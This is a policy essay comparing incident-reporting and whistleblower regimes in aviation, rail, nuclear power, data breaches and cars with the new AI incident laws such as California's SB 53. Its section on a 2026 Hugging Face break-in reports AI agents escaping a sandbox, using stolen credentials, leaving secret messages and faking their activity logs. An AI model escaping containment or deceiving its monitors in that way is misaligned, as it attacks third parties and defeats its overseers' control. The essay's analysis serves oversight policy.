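The shortcut is hard to judge because the pilot chose to skip the check but did not choose the wrong altitude. The FAA could therefore argue about whether the violation was inadvertent. The result of the substitution test depends on what other pilots at the airline do. If most of them skip the check because the schedule leaves no time for it, dismissing one of them leaves the danger in place. The pilot is more to blame if everyone else performs the check.

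The more widespread a dangerous habit becomes, the more easily each person who follows it passes the test. Passing can show that someone does not deserve punishment, but it does not show that the practice is safe. The result also depends on who applies the test. A manager who wrote the tight schedule has a reason to think a good pilot would have found the time, which is an argument for including a union representative, as ASAP does.

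The FAA's waiver departs from just culture in that its protection depends partly on luck. The pilot who entered the wrong altitude keeps the waiver if no other aircraft is nearby but loses it if the mistake leads to an accident, although the conduct is identical. There are reasons to exclude accidents, since someone has to investigate them and the public would probably not accept a rule that let a pilot avoid a penalty for one by submitting a report.

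### Do learning and punishment need separate systems?

Many designers of reporting systems conclude that one body should collect reports for learning and another should punish. Because the threat of a fine deters people from reporting, Wei and Heim suggest that a government with both aims may need several single-purpose systems. Charles Billings, one of ASRS's founders, went further and opposed mandatory reporting, according to Aerossurance's *NASA ASRS at 40 and the Continued Challenge of Timeliness for Safety*.

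A concern with punishment can affect what the recipient of a report sees, although the argument is usually about the reporter. At the NTSB's meeting on the 2025 collision over the Potomac, an investigator said that the FAA had mostly reviewed close encounters one at a time, asking whether someone had broken a rule. "The pattern was missed," she said, according to the Washington Examiner. A helicopter and an airliner can come dangerously close while both crews follow the rules, and a reviewer looking for violations will close that file. She also told the board that staff in the FAA's air traffic arm feared retaliation, and that managers often discouraged reporting because reports made a facility look bad.

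The FAA had plenty of reporting channels by then. Wei and Heim count at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers. Air traffic controllers have their own, which sets the terms of their protection in place of the ASRS waiver. These formal protections did not stop managers from discouraging reports. Daleo (2026), in *New Report Highlights Continued Aviation Safety Concerns at Reagan National*, writes that a National Academies review found hazardous gaps persisting near the airport in November 2026, after the collision.

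The European Union uses mandatory as well as voluntary reporting to learn about safety risks. Its Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, obliges pilots, controllers, mechanics and other aviation workers to report listed types of occurrence within 72 hours, normally to their own organisation. The organisation then has 72 hours to notify the national authority. It must also analyse the occurrence and, if it finds a safety risk, send the authority preliminary results within 30 days and, in principle, final results within three months. ASRS sets no comparable deadline for those who receive its alerts.

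In return, the regulation protects the people it compels to report. Employers may not penalise staff because of what a report contains, and governments may not bring proceedings over unintentional violations they learn of only through a report. The protection does not cover wilful misconduct, or a manifest and serious disregard of an obvious risk combined with a profound failure of professional responsibility. The pilot who took the shortcut would therefore probably have a stronger claim to protection in Europe than under the FAA's waiver. Each organisation must also write down how it will apply just culture, after consulting staff representatives.

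In 2001, Denmark passed a law that made reporting compulsory for aviation workers, gave them confidentiality and immunity, and made it an offence to reveal a reporter's identity. *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by a working group of the Global Aviation Information Network, reports that controllers at Naviair, the Danish air traffic control provider, filed 980 reports in the first year under the law, up from about 15 a year before it.

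Denmark introduced the duty to report and the protection for reporters together, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the increase in reports. The increase also does not prove that flying became safer. But the case does refute the claim that workers will never report their own mistakes when reporting is mandatory.

Both approaches try to stop a report from becoming evidence against its author. ASRS does this by sending the report to an agency that cannot punish the reporter and soon removes the reporter's name. The European regulation instead restricts how employers and authorities may use the information they hold. That restriction is easier to break, and it leaves national criminal law intact, so a European pilot has to trust the employer, the aviation authority and the local prosecutor. American pilots did not trust the FAA in 1975, while Danish controllers trusted their new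 law, perhaps because their own association had campaigned for it.

The benefit of the European approach is that a duty covers people who would never volunteer, and gives the authority a basis for demanding follow-up. A country whose workers distrust the regulator would do better to begin with a neutral recipient. ("Separate systems" is therefore advice about trust, and should carry less weight where trust already exists.)

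### Two railway schemes

American railways are a good test of whether the aviation model transfers, because they borrowed so much of it. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates rail safety, began testing the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) in 2007. Workers report to NASA, which oversees both C3RS and ASRS, according to NASA's *Supporting Statement* on renewing the two information collections. As the neutral recipient, NASA removes identifying details and passes the report to a review team from the railroad, its unions and the FRA, similar to ASAP's three-party committee.

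Evaluators reported early improvements at one pilot site, which moved more cars between incidents after joining, had better relations between workers and managers, and had fewer disciplinary cases. They compared the site before and after it joined, and the site had agreed to take part, so other changes may explain some of the improvement. Part of the drop in disciplinary cases also comes from the scheme's own rules, which forbid discipline in some cases.

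Most railroads still stayed out of the scheme. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, counted 23 participants among about 800 railroads in 2022. That count understates the scheme's size, because many of the 800 are tiny and the participants included Amtrak, the national passenger railway. But none of the largest freight railroads took part.

In February 2023 a Norfolk Southern freight train carrying hazardous chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio. The following month, the largest freight railroads promised to join the confidential reporting scheme. Norfolk Southern started a pilot in 2024 for about 1,000 workers at three locations, and BNSF began one for its dispatchers, but both covered only a small part of the workforce. The main obstacle was disagreement over discipline. The freight railroads wanted to remain free to punish some workers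 who reported violations, such as repeat offenders, and the unions objected that this would destroy confidence in the scheme.

NASA's neutrality was therefore not enough, and the important difference between aviation and rail is who can punish the person reporting. The FAA issues pilots' licences and can suspend them, so in 1975 it could offer a waiver to every pilot at once. American railroads certify their own train drivers under federal rules and discipline them as employees. The FRA can waive its own penalties, but a worker who fears dismissal also needs a promise from the railroad, and C3RS has to get that promise one company at a time.

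Britain's Confidential Incident Reporting and Analysis System (CIRAS) requires less from companies. Researchers at the University of Strathclyde started it with the train operator ScotRail in 1996. After a collision at Ladbroke Grove in London killed 31 people in 1999, the government had it extended to the whole national railway.

A worker calls or writes to CIRAS, whose staff prepare a version of the concern that does not identify the worker and send it to the company responsible. CIRAS then passes the company's reply to the worker. Because CIRAS keeps reporters' names, it can tell them what happened to their reports, an ability ASRS gave up when it chose to return the strip.

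CIRAS offers no waiver of discipline. It protects people who report by keeping their identity from their employer, so a company can join without giving up its right to discipline anyone. This suits a track worker worried about fatigue or a badly planned shift. It does less for a driver who has passed a red signal, because the signalling system will have recorded the event and the employer can still discipline the driver. CIRAS has far wider participation than C3RS, but it receives far fewer reports than ASRS and encourages fewer admissions of error. Britain's experience suggests that rail companies will take part in confidential reporting if government insists and the scheme leaves their disciplinary powers intact.

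### What aviation had, and what AI has

Aviation had four advantages: workers with licences to protect, strong unions, a neutral body to receive reports, and companies that suffered from one another's crashes. Frontier AI companies have these advantages only in part.

| Condition | Aviation | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Licences to protect | The regulator can suspend a licence, and so can promise not to | No licence; the employer controls most of what a worker can lose |
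| Unions | Pilots' and controllers' unions negotiated the terms | Few researchers have a union that bargains over discipline |
| A neutral recipient | NASA, with its own experts and no power to punish | Possible, but no body has NASA's standing with both staff and companies |
| Shared losses from accidents | Strong, with common aircraft, airspace and public confidence | Partial, with common methods but fierce rivalry and secrecy |

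The most important difference is that AI researchers have no licence for a government agency to protect. They fear dismissal, lost equity or blacklisting, which an agency cannot waive. AI resembles American rail in this respect. An AI version of ASRS that promised only immunity from government penalties would not give most employees the protection they need. It would have to conceal their identity from their employer, as CIRAS does, or obtain a binding promise from each company not to retaliate.

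A law could impose that promise, as Regulation 376/2014 does. If a company makes the promise voluntarily, its reliability depends on who can enforce it, which in aviation has often been the union. An AI company could set up a committee on the ASAP model and let staff elect a member, but it could dismiss that member, unlike an official employed by a union.

The neutral recipient is the easiest of the four to create. Wei and Heim note that bills in Congress have proposed establishing or exploring voluntary AI incident reporting within the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The institute writes technical standards and, like NASA, does not regulate the companies concerned. Existing AI incident databases are independent and depend on submissions from the public, but Wei and Heim find that they lack industry cooperation and often the detail needed to learn from an incident.

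A neutral recipient of AI reports would also need expertise. NASA already had a research group studying human error when it took on ASRS, and the system's staff could discuss a landing approach with a pilot as colleagues. The recipient of AI reports would need people who understand how companies train and test models, and the same companies are trying to hire those people. It would also need money that does not depend on the companies' goodwill. The FAA pays for most of ASRS, so the system is less independent than it looks. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* reports that when some pilots worried about cuts in 2025, officials told AOPA that the system was undergoing a routine review.

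Shared losses give companies a reason to tell competitors about their mistakes. A crash can frighten passengers away from every airline, and TWA could have used United's warning the day it was written because both airlines flew the same approach. AI companies have some of this common interest. A technique that defeats one model's safeguards may defeat another's, and when an OpenAI model escaped into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, it showed that one company's failure can harm another. But airlines can describe a dangerous approach without giving away trade secrets, while a detailed account of how a model failed may reveal how the company trained it.

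Confidentiality is also harder to protect at a frontier AI company than in aviation. ASRS can hide a pilot among many thousands who fly similar aircraft, but a report about an unusual AI experiment may point to a team of five even after an analyst has removed every name. To protect the team, the recipient might have to delay publication or combine several reports, and would lose some useful detail by doing so.

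The other difference is in the kinds of problems people report. Aviation offers protection in exchange for an honest account, which works best for someone who has made a mistake. People at AI companies make such mistakes too. An engineer may give a software agent too many permissions, or connect a supposedly isolated test to the internet, and notice before any harm is done. Just culture fits these cases well, and the engineer's account could help every other company that runs similar tests.

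Many of the concerns that AI employees have raised in public are objections to their managers' decisions, such as launching a model too soon. These employees have broken no rule, so a waiver of penalties doesn't help them, and removing names does little when the decision itself identifies the company. An AI version of the Aviation Safety Reporting System could collect reports of employees' own mistakes without resolving these objections.

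## What makes a legal duty to report incidents effective?

Companies can decline to join a confidential reporting scheme, as most American railroads did, but a legal duty to report is compulsory. A duty that falls on the company can produce reports even where employees are afraid to speak publicly, if someone in management knows what happened.

A legal duty to report incidents has four parts. The trigger defines which events a company must report. The deadline sets how long the company has to report and when that time starts. The recipient is the agency that takes the report, and the penalty is what the company faces if it fails to report.

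One can compare the company's decision with the employee's. If it cares only about money, it reports when

K < d × F

Here K is the cost of reporting, including any resulting lawsuits and bad publicity, d is the chance that the authorities would otherwise discover and prove the violation, and F is the penalty. With a penalty of $1 million and a 10% chance of discovery and proof, the expected cost of silence is $100,000, and a single lawsuit can cost more. A larger penalty helps, and so does a clear rule about which events must be reported. If a company can plausibly argue that the rule didn't cover an event, the authorities will struggle to prove a violation even when they know exactly what happened.

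### A blown fuse in Kansas

Operators of American nuclear reactors must report many events that have harmed nobody. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, known as 10 CFR 50.72, sets their deadlines for telling the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses the plants:

- **One hour** after the operator declares an emergency, or departs from the plant's operating limits under a rule that permits it.
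- **Four hours** after, for example, the protection system shuts down a running reactor. The same deadline applies if the operator plans a news release about a matter of health or safety.
- **Eight hours** after, for example, a main safety barrier becomes seriously degraded, or an ambulance takes a radioactively contaminated person to hospital.

The eight-hour list also includes any condition that "could have prevented" a safety system from doing its job. Under the rule, those jobs are shutting down the reactor, removing leftover heat, controlling the release of radioactive material, and limiting the consequences of an accident. An operator has to ask whether the system would have worked in an accident. The operator does not have to report the failure of a single component if a backup in the same system was ready to take over.

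The NRC's *Event Notification Report for October 21, 2025* (2025) contains a typical case. At 6:10 that morning, workers at the Wolf Creek plant in Kansas were loading fuel into the shut-down reactor when an electrical disturbance triggered a signal to isolate the control room's ventilation. One of the two air-conditioning units failed to start because of a blown fuse, and the other was out of service for planned maintenance. Both halves of the control room's emergency ventilation system were unavailable for 10 minutes.

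The workers stopped moving fuel, and nobody was hurt. The plant notified the NRC seven hours and 27 minutes after the event, just inside the limit, and also told the NRC's resident inspector. An operator with an inspector on site must expect the agency to hear about a failure even if the operator doesn't report it, so d is high.

Operators do not have to be certain before they report. On 12 November 2025, a valve in an emergency cooling system at the Fermi plant in Michigan would not open during a test while the reactor was at full power. The operator reported this within six and a half hours. Further analysis showed that the system would have worked with the valve closed, and the operator withdrew the report 48 days after the event, according to the NRC's *Event Notification Report for December 31, 2025* (2025). The words "at the time of discovery" in the rule allow an operator to judge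 an event by what it knows that day.

While an event continues, the operator must also immediately report the results of its assessments and any "plant behavior that is not understood." It must keep a line open to the NRC if the agency asks.

The notifications show that companies can report failed safeguards within hours. It is harder to tell whether the notifications have prevented accidents, because serious reactor accidents are too rare for a meaningful comparison of their frequency before and after a reporting rule.

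### Data breaches and identity theft

Data-breach laws offer a better chance to measure results. All 50 American states require companies to notify people whose personal information a breach has exposed, and some also require them to notify a regulator (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). Researchers can compare these laws because the states adopted them at different times and with different terms.

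The legal scholar Aniket Kesari did so in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (2023), using complaints of identity theft to the Federal Trade Commission. Comparing an adopting state with the average of the others would mislead if its complaints were already rising faster. He therefore used a method called synthetic control. For each state that adopted a provision, it builds a comparison from a weighted mix of states that had not, choosing the weights so that the mix matches the adopter's complaints in the years before adoption. The estimated effect is the gap that opens afterwards:

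effect = complaints in the adopting state − complaints in the weighted mix

If the adopter then has 90 complaints per 100,000 people and the mix has 100, the estimate is a 10% fall.

Kesari found that a basic duty to tell customers about a data breach had little effect. Where companies also had to notify a state regulator, complaints fell by 10.1%. Breach laws commonly excuse companies that lose encrypted data, although encryption doesn't protect the data if the thief also has the key. Where states closed this loophole, complaints fell by 13.1%.

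These results suggest that it matters both who receives a report and what triggers the duty to report. A customer who learns of a breach can change a password, whereas a regulator can compare companies and ask one of them why it keeps losing data. The regulator's scrutiny gives a company a reason to spend more on security before the next breach.

The study measured complaints rather than thefts, and a state that tightened its breach law may have taken other steps against identity theft at the same time. But notified customers are probably more likely to complain, which would hide some of the law's benefit. The study is still unusual in connecting the design of a reporting duty to the harm it was meant to reduce.

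### When is a car defective?

American carmakers must tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) about a safety defect within five working days of determining that one exists. The company makes that determination itself, so if it never decides that a fault is a safety defect, the five-day period never begins.

General Motors engineers knew by 2005 that the ignition switch in some small cars could slip out of position and stall the engine on the road. They classified this as a customer convenience problem, since the driver could still steer and brake. But the slipping switch also cut power to the airbags. GM did not begin recalling the cars until February 2014, and its compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths.

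The lawyer Anton Valukas, who investigated the delay for GM's board in 2014, found that the engineers had not understood how their own car worked. The delay was therefore partly an honest mistake, but GM had also taught its staff to avoid legal terms. A 2008 training presentation, which NHTSA cited when it penalised the company, told employees not to write words such as "defect" and gave "does not perform to design" as an alternative. The penalty was $35 million, the most NHTSA could impose at the time, and GM's revenue the year before was about $155 billion.

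Congress had already tried to make carmakers' duties depend less on their own judgement. A law passed in 2000 also requires them to send NHTSA regular counts of claims about deaths and injuries, whether or not they think a defect was responsible. Honda left 1,729 such claims out of its reports over 11 years. It blamed data-entry and programming errors and an overly narrow definition of a written notice, and paid $70 million in 2015. Counting claims leaves companies less room for dispute than judging whether a defect exists, but they can still dispute which claims to include.

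### What the AI laws require

Several laws now require AI developers to report incidents. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all use the same definition of a "critical safety incident" (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). The European Union's AI Act has separate reporting duties for the most capable general-purpose models (Article 55) and for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants (Article 73).

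| Law | Trigger | Clock | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, since January 2026 | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, police or another suitable authority | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours after determining that one occurred | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
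| EU AI Act, Article 55, since August 2025 | Serious incident involving a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher |
| EU AI Act, Article 73, delayed in practice | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | 15 days at most; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authority | Set by national law |

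The EU's digital omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, so it will have little practical effect before those dates.

The EU's reporting duty also depends mainly on harm, but its threshold is lower than California's. Its definition of a serious incident includes serious damage to property or the environment, and violations of laws that protect fundamental rights. For general-purpose models, a voluntary code of practice defines "without undue delay" more exactly. It allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, including one in which the model copies itself out of the company's control.

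The text of SB 53, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has some less obvious weaknesses. Every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations must report critical safety incidents, but the penalty for failing to report applies only to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The maximum penalty is $1 million, about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest of these developers. An earlier version of the bill allowed $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis.

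A report needs to contain only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. The Office of Emergency Services must review reports from developers but doesn't have to review those from the public. The law doesn't require the office to investigate, reply or order a remedy. The office may pass reports to the Legislature, the governor or federal agencies, but nobody can obtain them through a public-records request. From January 2027, it must publish an annual summary that doesn't identify any company.

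SB 53 collects some information before harm occurs. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of models, normally every three months. The law also protects certain employees who disclose catastrophic risks and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel. But the summaries are a company's own forecasts, and the company may not foresee the failure that actually happens.

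### The break-in at Hugging Face

SB 53 had its first serious test in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out attacks. The models ran in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment whose only route to the internet was an internal service that fetched software packages.

KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models then found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to move from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They reasoned that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the answers to their test, and broke into its systems with stolen credentials. Hugging Face detected the attack, shut it down and announced it on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models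 were responsible.

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm. The first is theft of or tampering with a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, that results in death or injury. The second is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The third is loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury. Hundreds of agents can therefore escape a company's control and attack another business without meeting any of these three definitions, if nobody is hurt and the damage does not exceed $1 billion.

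The remaining kind of incident involves a model that deceives its developer. It requires no injury, but an incident must meet all three conditions to qualify.

| Condition | Words of the statute | The Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring" | Arguable in July; stronger after investigators reported in August |
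| Not a planned test of deception | "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" | Probably met |
| Greater danger | "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" | Disputed |

Arnold and Llerena wrote in July that the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The agents may have merely used every available means to solve a task. In late August METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that the agents had left one another secret messages. It also reported that they had faked parts of their own activity logs, which is much better evidence of deception than an escape.

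KQED reports that the law's second condition expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and the wording supports them, because it excludes only evaluations designed to produce the behaviour in question. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking on set tasks inside a sandbox, and did not intend the models to leave the sandbox or mislead the company.

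Arnold and Llerena consider the final condition the hardest to meet. Nobody was injured, the financial damage was limited, and almost any improvement in a model's abilities could be said to increase risk. One could reasonably reply that the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and that this was such an attack on a small scale. But the law does not define how large an increase must be to count as "material", or what baseline to measure it against.

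Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the event "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. He spoke about two weeks before METR's findings on the faked logs. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, told the same hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

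The sequence shows a problem with the definition. The company must decide whether a model deceived it, and whether the deception increased the risk of a catastrophe, before it knows whether it has to report. Those are among the questions an investigation would answer. By contrast, the Fermi plant first reported a stuck valve, then worked out what it meant over the following weeks.

People outside OpenAI learned as much as they did because the company chose to tell them. It invited METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, to investigate, but limited them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem, both of which a regulator would have wanted to ask about.

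Other laws might have required some disclosure. Merken and Scarcella explain that a public company must disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and that data breach laws apply if personal information leaks. But a company that discovers alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to tell anyone unless the incident involves a data breach, affects investors, harms consumers or falls under a rule specific to its industry.

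### What OpenAI asked California to change

*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 22 August OpenAI called for a stronger SB 53, a law it had opposed. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's proposals. One would require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for behaviour that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information. The other would strengthen cybersecurity throughout a model's development, to stop models from bypassing a company's internal controls.

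The word "could" would bring the law closer to the nuclear rule. The proposal would clearly cover the attack on Hugging Face, but it is still fairly narrow. Shortly before OpenAI admitted responsibility for that attack, it disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a public site for sharing code. That model may not have bypassed anyone else's security or exposed confidential information, so its escape might not be covered. The passages that Engadget quotes also include a call for monitoring, but no requirement that companies report what they find.

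Arnold and Llerena propose that companies report a wider range of events: those that are unexpected, that point to advanced abilities in fields such as biology or hacking, or that expose failures of safety and security. Theft of a model and loss of control would count even if nobody was harmed. If a full report would hinder efforts to stop an incident, the company could send a simple notice and give the details later.

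A trigger modelled directly on 10 CFR 50.72 might cover any condition that, at the time of discovery, could have prevented the company from containing, monitoring or shutting down a model. The escape from OpenAI's sandbox would have met this test once the agents reached the internet, before they attacked anyone. A monitoring system that stopped working overnight would also meet it, even if no model misbehaved in the meantime.

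Nuclear reporting rules would be difficult to apply to AI because AI companies write their own safety frameworks under SB 53, and these differ. A nuclear plant has written operating limits that the NRC has approved, and it is clear which systems perform which safety function. A regulator would have to define those functions for AI first. Otherwise a developer could avoid reporting a failed control by claiming that it had never relied on that control, much as GM's engineers treated a stalling engine as an inconvenience.

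### Australia hears in September about June

The case of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, shows how much depends on when a reporting deadline starts to run. *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (SBS News, 2026) reports that the intrusion by one of OpenAI's agents happened in June, and that OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

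OpenAI discovered the intrusion in August and told the government between 10 and 40 days later, depending on the exact date of discovery. Under a 15-day deadline like California's, it would have been on time only if it discovered the intrusion on or after 26 August. The intrusion happened at least a month before OpenAI discovered it, and a deadline that runs from discovery doesn't count that time. A company with poor monitoring can therefore meet its deadline and still report an incident months after it happened.

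Setting the reporting deadline from the date of the event would be unfair to a company that had no way of knowing about it, and might tempt the company not to report incidents it discovered late. A separate duty to monitor, such as the one OpenAI proposed, addresses late discovery more directly. Nuclear operators must test their safety systems regularly and report what they find, including qualifying events that occurred up to three years earlier.

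The Medicare case also shows a gap in who must be told. Even if the intrusion had met SB 53's definition, OpenAI's 15-day report would have gone to an emergency agency in California. The law lets that agency share reports with other American authorities, but does not require anyone to tell the organisation whose systems a model entered. Data-breach laws mainly require telling the victims, who can then change their passwords or look for further damage. Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its systems without being told, but other organisations may not.

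### The case against low thresholds

A low threshold can bury the important reports. Suppose an agency can examine 200 reports a year. If N is the number of reports it receives, S is the number of serious ones among them, and staff pick which reports to read at random, then the number of serious reports they examine is on average

S × min(1, 200/N)

The figures below are invented.

| Threshold | Reports received | Serious ones among them | Serious ones examined |
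|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| Medium | 200 | 12 | 12 |
| Low | 2,000 | 15 | 1.5 |

The lowest threshold brings in the largest number of serious incidents, but the agency examines the fewest of them. The FAA had thousands of reports from around Reagan National and missed the pattern in them. But an agency doesn't have to choose at random which reports to read. If staff could quickly and correctly set aside 1,800 trivial reports, they would have time to examine all 15 serious ones.

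Heavy penalties can make over-reporting worse. A company that risks a large fine for failing to report, and nothing for reporting too much, will report anything doubtful to protect itself. Előd Takáts's *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011) models this behaviour among banks, which must report suspected money laundering. In the model, when the fines for missing a suspicious transaction are very high, banks report so many transactions that the authorities can no longer tell which ones matter. A law that is vague about which incidents to report and imposes high penalties would push AI companies to over-report too.

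Kesari's study also supports setting some minimum level of risk below which incidents need not be reported. State laws that did not exempt low-risk breaches were associated with an increase of about 4% in identity-theft complaints. One plausible explanation is that people who receive many pointless notices stop reading them. This applies more to customers than to a regulator with trained staff, but a regulator's attention is limited too.

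The nuclear industry has argued for years that its reporting duties are excessive. The notifications listed on the same day as Wolf Creek's include one about a worker who fell into the water of a reactor cavity in Michigan and one about a gauge stolen from a parked vehicle near Los Angeles. In an earlier revision of the rules, NRC staff recommended dropping a duty to report whenever a plant was outside its "design basis" (the conditions its designers had planned for), because some of the resulting reports had little safety significance. They kept the duty to report conditions that could have disabled a safety function.

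In 2018 the industry's trade association went further and asked the NRC to abolish all non-emergency notifications, according to Nuclear News' *NRC to consider eliminating nonemergency notification requirements* (2021). NRC staff later concluded that the agency could drop six kinds, including notification that an emergency cooling system had discharged water into the reactor's coolant. The rule still required that notification in July 2026.

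The companies asking for fewer reporting duties had to carry out those duties themselves, but their argument had some force. In comments to the NRC on GovInfo, several said that they learned mainly from the more detailed written reports that plants must file later, and would lose little without the immediate ones. This is an argument for cutting duplication, because nuclear plants would still send written reports and have inspectors on site if the NRC dropped some of the telephone calls. By contrast, California may receive no report at all of an AI incident that falls below SB 53's threshold.

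The Office of Emergency Services has defended the high threshold, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable." That is a sensible reason to exclude routine incidents such as phishing, which presumably happen at AI companies too, but it does not explain why the law should leave out an attack by a developer's own models on another company. Because so few companies train such models, even a much lower threshold would probably produce far fewer reports than aviation does.

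A wide trigger is also less burdensome if each report is short. Arnold and Llerena argue that laws requiring so little information could cover more kinds of event, and that companies could report the less urgent ones periodically. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, list the sorting of incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. They also say the state will need to ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents.

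Nobody can set the right reporting threshold at the first attempt, and the NRC has been adjusting its own since 1983. Arnold and Llerena therefore want agencies to have the power to refine the threshold as they learn which events matter. SB 53 does not give the Office of Emergency Services that power. It requires California's Department of Technology to recommend annual updates to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but not to the definition of a "critical safety incident".

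## Do laws against retaliation protect people who report?

If a company decides that an incident falls below the threshold for reporting, the authorities may hear of it only from an employee. Laws against retaliation are meant to make that disclosure safer. They mostly let employees sue or complain to an agency after being dismissed, and rarely prevent the dismissal itself. Few employees who sue or complain win a ruling.

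### What the employee has to prove

A retaliation claim usually has four parts, and it fails if the employer defeats any one of them. The law must cover the employee, and it must protect disclosing that information to that recipient. The employer must have harmed the employee, for example by dismissing or demoting them, and the disclosure must have helped cause the harm.

Laws vary most in whom they cover and which reports they protect. Some cover only employees, while others include contractors and job applicants. Many American laws protect only reports of illegal conduct, but New York's also protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. Employees generally don't need to be right to be protected. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide by advocates for whistleblowers, recommends protecting any belief that a reasonable person with similar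 expertise would hold in the same circumstances. A law may also protect someone who reports to the attorney general but not someone who tells a journalist the same facts.

An employee who wins a retaliation case may get their job back and recover lost pay, legal fees and sometimes further damages. Some laws also let a court order temporary relief while the case continues. This can help more than a later award, because a researcher who spends years out of a fast-moving field may struggle to return.

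Cause is difficult to prove because the employer nearly always gives another reason for the dismissal, and it holds most of the evidence.

### One dismissal under three standards

Suppose an engineer at an AI company warns the attorney general that the company's agents could break out of their test environment. Five weeks later the company dismisses her for copying confidential files to her own laptop. She did copy them, but so had two colleagues, and the company dismissed one and gave the other a written warning. Her manager had complained in a message that she was "making trouble".

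A judge who hears this evidence thinks there is an 80% chance that her report contributed to her dismissal, and a 60% chance that the company would have dismissed her over the files even if she had never reported anything. These estimates are compatible because a manager can have both reasons for dismissing her even if the files alone would have been enough.

Under a strict standard, the engineer must prove that she would more likely than not have kept her job if she had not made the report. The judge puts the probability at 40%, so she loses.

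Under a more lenient standard, she has to prove only that the report was a "contributing factor". The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway. Courts don't attach a number to that phrase, but suppose it means 75%.

| Standard | What the engineer must prove | What the company must then prove | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | The report was decisive: over 50% needed, judge finds 40% | Nothing | She loses |
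| Contributing factor, ordinary burden on the company | The report played a part: over 50% needed, judge finds 80% | It would have dismissed her anyway: over 50% needed, judge finds 60% | She loses |
| Contributing factor, heavy burden on the company | The report played a part: over 50% needed, judge finds 80% | It would have dismissed her anyway: 75% needed, judge finds 60% | She wins |

The engineer wins only if the contributing-factor test applies and the company must meet the heavier burden of proof. On these assumptions, the strict and lenient standards lead to different results when the chance that the company would have dismissed her anyway is between 50% and 75%. Above 75%, she loses under both.

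The burden of proof also determines whose case missing records weaken. If the company kept no notes on why it treated the two colleagues differently, this hurts the engineer under the strict standard and the company under the lenient one.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 federal law that protects employees who report fraud at public companies, borrowed the lenient "contributing factor" standard from a law for aviation workers. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Trevor Murray, a strategist whom the bank UBS had dismissed, did not have to prove that the bank intended to retaliate. An appeals court still threw out his jury verdict in 2025, 13 years after his dismissal, because the trial judge had explained "contributing factor" too loosely.

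SB 53 uses the same two steps. A company that fails to disprove the report's influence can still win at the second step, and the employee may then have to pay their own legal fees. Borkenheim's *Courts Clarify California Whistleblower Law* describes a ruling under the state's general whistleblower law that an employee is not the "prevailing party", and so cannot recover legal fees, if the employer would have made the same decision anyway.

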